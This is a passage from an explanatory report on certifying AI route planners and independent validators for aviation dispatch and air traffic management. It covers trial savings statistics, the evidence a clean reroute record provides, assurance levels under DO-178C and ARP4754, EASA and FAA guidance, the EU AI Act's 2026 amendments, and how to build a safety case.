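| Dynamic Weather Routes, first month | Storms, traffic conflicts, crowded sectors, special-use airspace | Airline staff, crew, controller | 67 minutes on 12 flights | 2 of 83 acceptable routes entered a crowded sector |
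| TASAR | Traffic, weather, restricted airspace | Crew, controller | Advance estimate of over a million gallons a year | None in the headline figures |
| Flyways | Weather, wind, traffic | Dispatcher, captain, FAA | 5.3 minutes per affected flight | None in the headline figures |
| SMART | Weather, traffic, airport capacity, staffing | FAA staff at three levels, airline | 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons per rerouted flight | None in the 10 November figures |

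### Why savings say little about safety

A planner can save time by breaking a rule. On the invented flight, Route B was six minutes shorter than Route A because it crossed a closed zone. Route B would look like the better plan in a table that listed only savings, so without a validator, a planner that broke more rules would score better.

Savings are also easy to overstate when the planner does the measuring. Suppose the true savings from possible reroutes average 2 minutes, with a standard deviation of 3, and the planner's estimates contain errors of the same size. If both follow bell curves, a reroute with an estimated saving of 8 minutes will really save

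$$2 + \frac{3^2}{3^2+3^2}\,(8-2) = 5 \text{ minutes}$$

on average. Staff see only the proposals with the largest estimates, and those are the ones most likely to contain a lucky error. The planner can be right on average across all reroutes and still exaggerate the savings on the ones it proposes.

An airline can avoid this problem by randomly withholding half of the proposals during the advisory stage and comparing actual flight times between the two halves. If flight times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the airline needs about 64 flights in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a saving of 5 minutes. That assumes staff use every proposal they see. If they accept only a third, as in the Flyways trial, the average saving falls to less than 2 minutes and the airline needs about 570 flights in each half.

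A short trial can produce convincing evidence of savings but little evidence of safety, because showing that a system rarely breaks a hard constraint takes far more flights.

### How much 180 clean reroutes would prove

The FAA has not said that the 180 reroutes were free of safety problems, but suppose they were. If each reroute had a chance $p$ of a problem, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in $n$ reroutes would be $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

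$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 180 reroutes, this gives about 1.7%, or one problem in 60 reroutes. The true rate may be far lower, but 180 reroutes are too few to show that.

To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 reroutes have a problem, the FAA would need about 30,000 reroutes without one. If one problem occurred, it would need about 47,000 reroutes in total. SMART averaged 3.6 reroutes a day in its first 50 days, and at that pace 30,000 would take 23 years. Nationwide use will be faster. At 100 a day, 30,000 would take ten months, but all those flights would be exposed to any problem the trial was meant to detect.

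The formula also assumes that the reroutes were independent, and they probably weren't. Delta's 29 flights on 4 November all avoided weather in the same region, so a single wrong forecast could have affected many of them. If $n$ flights come in groups of $k$, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of $r$, they are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent flights. If the 180 came in 20 groups of nine, with a correlation of 0.5, they would count as only 36. The upper limit would then be about 8%. A trial should therefore report how many separate days and weather systems it covered as well as how many flights.

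The bound rises further if reviewers miss problems. If they would notice only half, 180 apparently clean reroutes provide only as much evidence as 90, and the bound rises from 1.7% to 3.3%. The FAA would also have to define a problem. Requiring that no reroute break a hard constraint and that no controller have to reverse one for safety would be a much stronger test than requiring no accidents, which is very weak.

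### Signals that appear earlier

A trial can reveal problems with a planner before a serious failure occurs, because violations that the validator catches are more common than those it misses. Suppose a validator in shadow mode rejects 30 of 3,000 plans for real breaches. The planner's rate of caught violations is about 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 1.4%. If the number doubles to 60 in the next 3,000 plans after a planner update, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, and engineers can investigate before any flight uses a plan.

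A fall in caught violations is harder to interpret, because the planner may have improved or the validator may have stopped detecting some kinds of breach. Operators can tell these apart by sending the validator a few planted violations each day, as in simulation. The count of caught violations also leaves out errors that the validator cannot detect, such as a closure missing from the shared data feed. Finding those errors requires the held-out checks and separate data sources described earlier.

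Plans that come close to a limit are another early signal. For example, an airline could record how much fuel above the final reserve each aircraft has left on landing, for 10,000 flights before the trial and 10,000 during it.

| Fuel above the final reserve | Flights before the trial | Flights during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 40 minutes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Less than 30 minutes | 100 | 400 |
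| Less than 20 minutes | 10 | 80 |

No aircraft has landed below its reserve in either period, so a count of breaches shows no change. But before the trial, the number of flights fell tenfold with each ten-minute step, and if that pattern continued, about 1 flight in 100,000 would land below the reserve. During the trial, the number fell only fivefold with each step, and the same calculation gives about 3 flights in 10,000, roughly 30 times the earlier estimate.

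This kind of estimate is reliable only if the rarest cases have the same causes as the less rare ones. Ordinary headwinds may explain most landings with 20 minutes to spare, while a landing below the reserve might follow a blocked runway, and the airline can learn little about blocked runways from the other figures. The change between the two columns is firmer evidence than either estimate of the final risk.

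Savings can cause this shift even if every reroute is sensible. If flights regularly save 10 minutes, an airline may start loading less fuel because it expects the shorter route. If a controller then refuses the reroute, the aircraft flies the longer route with less spare fuel. The airline should therefore track how much fuel remains at landing on flights that did not get the proposed route.

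## What regulators ask for before approval

Regulators require more evidence than a successful trial before they approve a system for everyday use. How much more depends mainly on the harm a failure could cause and on whether the system is used in the aircraft, in an air traffic centre or at a dispatcher's desk.

### From hazards to assurance levels

Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways each function can fail and the worst plausible effect of each failure. A route planner might produce no route, an unlawful route, or a lawful but dangerous route. The severity of the effect determines the assurance level, which specifies how rigorously engineers must develop and check the system. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) explains that the levels in DO-178, the standard for airborne software, follow from requirements for the whole system under a companion standard,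 ARP4754.

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Largest acceptable rate for an airliner, per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually many deaths and loss of the aircraft | A | 1 in a billion | 71 |
| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or a few serious or fatal injuries | B | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin | C | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
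| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | D | about 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| None | E | no limit | 0 |

The levels differ in more than the number of objectives. At level A, someone other than the author must check the work for 30 of the 71 objectives, compared with 5 of the 62 at level C. Tests at both levels must run every statement in the code, but level A tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own.

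A validator's assurance level depends on which violations it could miss and what would catch them afterwards. Missing a plan that is 50 kg short of its fuel reserve would probably have a minor effect. Missing a plan with far too little fuel for an ocean crossing could be catastrophic, although the captain also checks the fuel. The assessment should also cover false rejections, because a validator that rejected every plan in flight could leave a crew without a new route.

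The rates in the table give a rough idea of how good a validator has to be. If $T$ is the acceptable rate per flight hour, $h$ the hours flown on each plan and $p$ the share of plans that break a limit, the validator's miss rate $m$ must satisfy

$$m \le \frac{T\,h}{p}$$

Suppose each plan covers two hours and the planner breaks a limit in 1 plan in 100. If every missed violation had the full effect, the validator could miss at most 1 violation in 500 for a major effect, 1 in 50,000 for a hazardous one and 1 in 5 million for a catastrophic one. Testers could support 1 in 500 by seeding 1,500 violations and confirming that the validator catches them all. For 1 in 5 million they would need to seed 15 million, so the evidence has to come largely from proofs and from the way engineers developed the software.

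### Giving the validator the higher level

If harm can occur only when two independent parts both make an error, ARP4754 lets engineers develop one part to the full assurance level and the other to a lower one. The validator could be at level A and the planner at level C for a catastrophic effect, or at B and D for a hazardous one. The planner needs a higher level if its errors could cause serious harm even when the validator works.

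This is especially useful for a learned planner. Conventional assurance depends on tracing source code back to requirements. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the joint AI committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that engineers cannot directly trace a trained model's inner design this way.

The argument for a lower planner level has several conditions:

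- Every plan goes through the validator, and the planner cannot change the validator's rules, data or verdicts.
- The validator has a rule for each hazard that the argument relies on it to prevent.
- Engineers have looked for faults that could defeat both programs.
- A safe fallback exists whenever the validator rejects a plan.
- Every part of the validator meets the higher level.

The condition on hazards is the hardest to meet. A validator with no rule on storms that may merge, for example, gives no grounds for lowering the planner's level for that hazard. Engineers may want to rely on the dispatcher instead. Alves and colleagues note that aviation assurance has traditionally depended on handing authority from an automated function to a person. But EASA (2026) warns in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and the experiments with airline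 pilots support this.

Requiring every part of the validator to meet the higher level rules out some convenient designs. If a language model reads closure notices and the validator relies on its output, the model is part of the validator. The airline would then need evidence for the model at the higher level, which it hoped to avoid.

Another objection concerns common-cause failures. *GURU* (2026) reports that operating experience with digital controls in nuclear plants points to software faults shared by identical copies as the main common-cause concern. The paper also warns that a model's estimates of its own uncertainty become less reliable when conditions differ from its training data, so a planner's confidence score cannot replace the validator.

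### EASA's concept paper and proposed rules

EASA's AI concept paper sets objectives for developers but is not law. Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2). A tool that suggests routes to a dispatcher would be Level 1. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, in which a person may supervise remotely or be absent.

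Some planners count as AI even though they have learned nothing from data. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, includes search and optimisation methods in the agency's definition of AI. A validator with hand-written rules probably falls outside that definition. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of Proposed Issue 03, reports that EASA distinguishes symbolic AI from ordinary programs, in which programmers wrote and can trace every rule.

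The same summary describes two ideas relevant to validators. At Level 3, an independent "operational oversight system" could do the monitoring in place of a human. Within limits, and with the approval of an EASA board, developers could also lower a system's assurance level by one step if they showed that the system made operations safer overall. An airline that also claimed a lower level because of its validator would be asking for two reductions and should have to justify both.

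EASA's rulemaking is further behind. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses on 10 September 2026, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the specifications to particular parts of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, but Ryan describes it as still to come.

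According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone website 120magl, the NPA focuses on supervised and unsupervised learning. It excludes systems that could fail catastrophically and AI verification tools whose work no person independently checks. If the summary is right, the proposal could cover a trained model that forecasts congestion, but not yet a language-model agent or a planner that learned by trial and error. It would also exclude an AI validator that works without independent human checks.

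Developers may struggle to meet the objectives even for systems within the scope. EASA asks for evidence that a system has no safety gaps anywhere in the conditions it is designed for. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests methods such as dividing those conditions into small boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each. Only 10 variables, such as wind, weight and traffic, with 10 ranges each would produce 10 billion boxes.

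*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have issued no guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use. Testing cannot cover every input, so researchers also try to prove properties of trained networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a proof of ten properties for early versions of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, but those networks were tiny compared with a language model.

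### The machine-learning standard and the FAA's roadmap

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee's August 2025 draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It applies only up to assurance level C for aircraft, or the corresponding limits for air traffic systems, and it excludes human factors and information security.

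The draft could suit a learned planner at level C paired with a conventional validator at level A, provided the planner used the permitted kind of learning. Engineers would still have to assess the hazards and justify the lower level.

The committee had aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A supporting report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. Some developers already use the draft. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) combines it with DO-178C, so the trained model goes through a learning process and then ordinary software assurance.

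The FAA has published principles rather than detailed requirements. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in July 2024, distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from models that continue to learn in service. The Air Current reports that the roadmap's seven principles favour introducing AI gradually and treat it as a tool rather than a human. The FAA acknowledged that the industry lacked a method for assuring AI safety, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA’s initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA also planned a policy statement for late 2024 telling applicants to disclose their use of AI early and discuss a certification path.

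*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US government's transport library, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. The research ended in September 2024, so it does not cover later work on the standard. A US applicant will probably have to work out much of the method with the FAA for each project.

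### Three routes to approval

| | Airborne equipment | Air traffic system | Airline ground software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Collision avoidance installed in an aircraft | SMART, or a controller's planning tool | A dispatcher's route planner and validator |
| Formal approval | The authority certifies the equipment as part of the aircraft or separately | The authority oversees the provider's changes; EU rules also cover equipment | Usually none for the software itself |
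| Usual software standard | DO-178C, levels A to E | DO-278A, levels 1 to 6, or ED-153, levels 1 to 4 | Chosen by the airline |
| Main responsibility | Manufacturer | Air traffic provider | Airline |

US airlines can use applications on pilots' tablets under an operating authorisation, instead of certifying them as installed equipment, if a failure would have no more than a minor effect. This route suits advisory tools like TASAR.

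The FAA buys, operates and regulates air traffic systems in the United States, although a separate FAA office oversees its air traffic organisation. Combining these roles in one agency makes published evidence more important, as the dispute over SMART's testing shows. The U.S. Department of Transportation's (2026) policy on its agencies' internal use of AI may also apply to tools that the FAA runs.

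An airline's ground software escapes aircraft certification, and no general rule makes the airline develop it to DO-178C. But the airline's operating certificate and safety duties still limit how dispatchers may use it. In the United States:

- The fuel, crew and dispatch rules apply to every flight, whatever software produced the plan.
- The airline's safety management system, required under Part 5 of the aviation regulations, must analyse the hazards of a new system and control unacceptable risks.
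- The FAA must approve the airline's system for obtaining forecasts of dangerous weather. A planner that made its own storm forecasts could therefore raise an approval question even if its route search did not.
- FAA inspectors can examine the airline's procedures, training and records.

EU airlines must have a management system that identifies hazards, and they remain responsible for work they contract out. Their national authority approves their fuel schemes, so an airline could need approval if an AI planner changed how it calculated contingency fuel.

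EASA's paper for Asia-Pacific regulators offers a principle that could apply to dispatch software. A tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification, meaning formal evidence that the tool is fit for its job, if someone or something fully and independently verifies its output. This supports spending more effort on the validator than on the planner. But full verification is a demanding condition, which a validator with no rule on storms would not meet. Staff also rely on the validator's verdict, so the airline needs strong evidence that the verdict is right.

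### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

For most transport equipment, the AI Act works through each industry's own rules instead of applying its high-risk duties directly. When lawmakers write rules for aircraft, trains, marine equipment and road vehicles, they must take into account the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. The Act's provision on automation bias would therefore apply to an aviation planning system through EASA's rules. The high-risk duties do apply directly to AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, which the Act lists as high-risk.

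Article 108 covers aviation. As passed in 2024, it listed the rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones, but not those on airline operations, which govern dispatch. EASA designed NPA 2025-07 for the domains in Article 108, with a framework it could later extend to others. The terms of reference for the rulemaking already list regulations on aircrew, aerodromes and ground handling.

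Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, such as road traffic management, and the 2028 date applies to AI in regulated products. The European Commission's proposal for these amendments also included changes to the EU's main aviation regulation, so an airline should check the final text before assuming that the Act does not cover dispatch software.

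### A safety case for a validator

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For a dispatch validator, the main claim might be that fewer than 1 flight in 100,000 leaves with an accepted plan that breaks a hard constraint.

| Claim | Evidence | Is there an accepted method? |
|---|---|---|
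| The rules are complete | A link from every relevant legal paragraph to a formula or a "cannot decide" result; a link from every hazard to a rule or another safeguard | Partly. Tracing rules is routine, but no method can show that the hazard list is complete |
| The code is correct | Boundary tests, a second implementation and proofs | Yes. DO-178C and its supplement on formal methods provide one |
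| The data is fit for use | Limits on the age and accuracy of each feed; tests with corrupted data | Partly. Standards cover navigation databases, but methods are lacking for language models that read free-text notices |
| The validator is independent | A list of shared code, data, staff and equipment; the miss rate on the planner's own mistakes | Partly. Engineers can analyse shared equipment, but lack an accepted way to bound shared misunderstandings |
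| A fallback is available | Fuel and weather checks for diversions; simulations in which the planner stops | Largely, for waiting at the gate and ordinary diversions. Methods are less settled when one fault affects many flights |
| Staff monitor its use | Caught violations, near-limit plans, overrides and results from planted faults | Partly. Safety management requires monitoring, but there is no accepted threshold for adequate human review |

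Someone outside the development team should try to disprove each claim. To test the claim about rules, a reviewer could ask dispatchers to describe dangerous flights that would still pass every check. Each example either needs a new rule or has to go on the list of hazards that the dispatcher must handle.

Regulators may still approve the system for some uses without the missing methods. An airline can restrict the system to short flights with several good diversion airports, or have dispatchers recheck the most important data. The safety case should state those restrictions, and the software should enforce them where it can. For example, if the evidence covers only flights of up to three hours, the validator should return "cannot decide" for a five-hour flight.

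The airline also has to decide which claims each change affects. A new closure feed means rechecking the claim about data, and a new duty rule means rechecking the claims about rules and code. If engineers retrain the planner, the proof of the validator's code still holds, but the validator's miss rate may change because the new planner makes different mistakes. The airline should repeat the independence tests and run the new planner in shadow mode before dispatchers use its plans.
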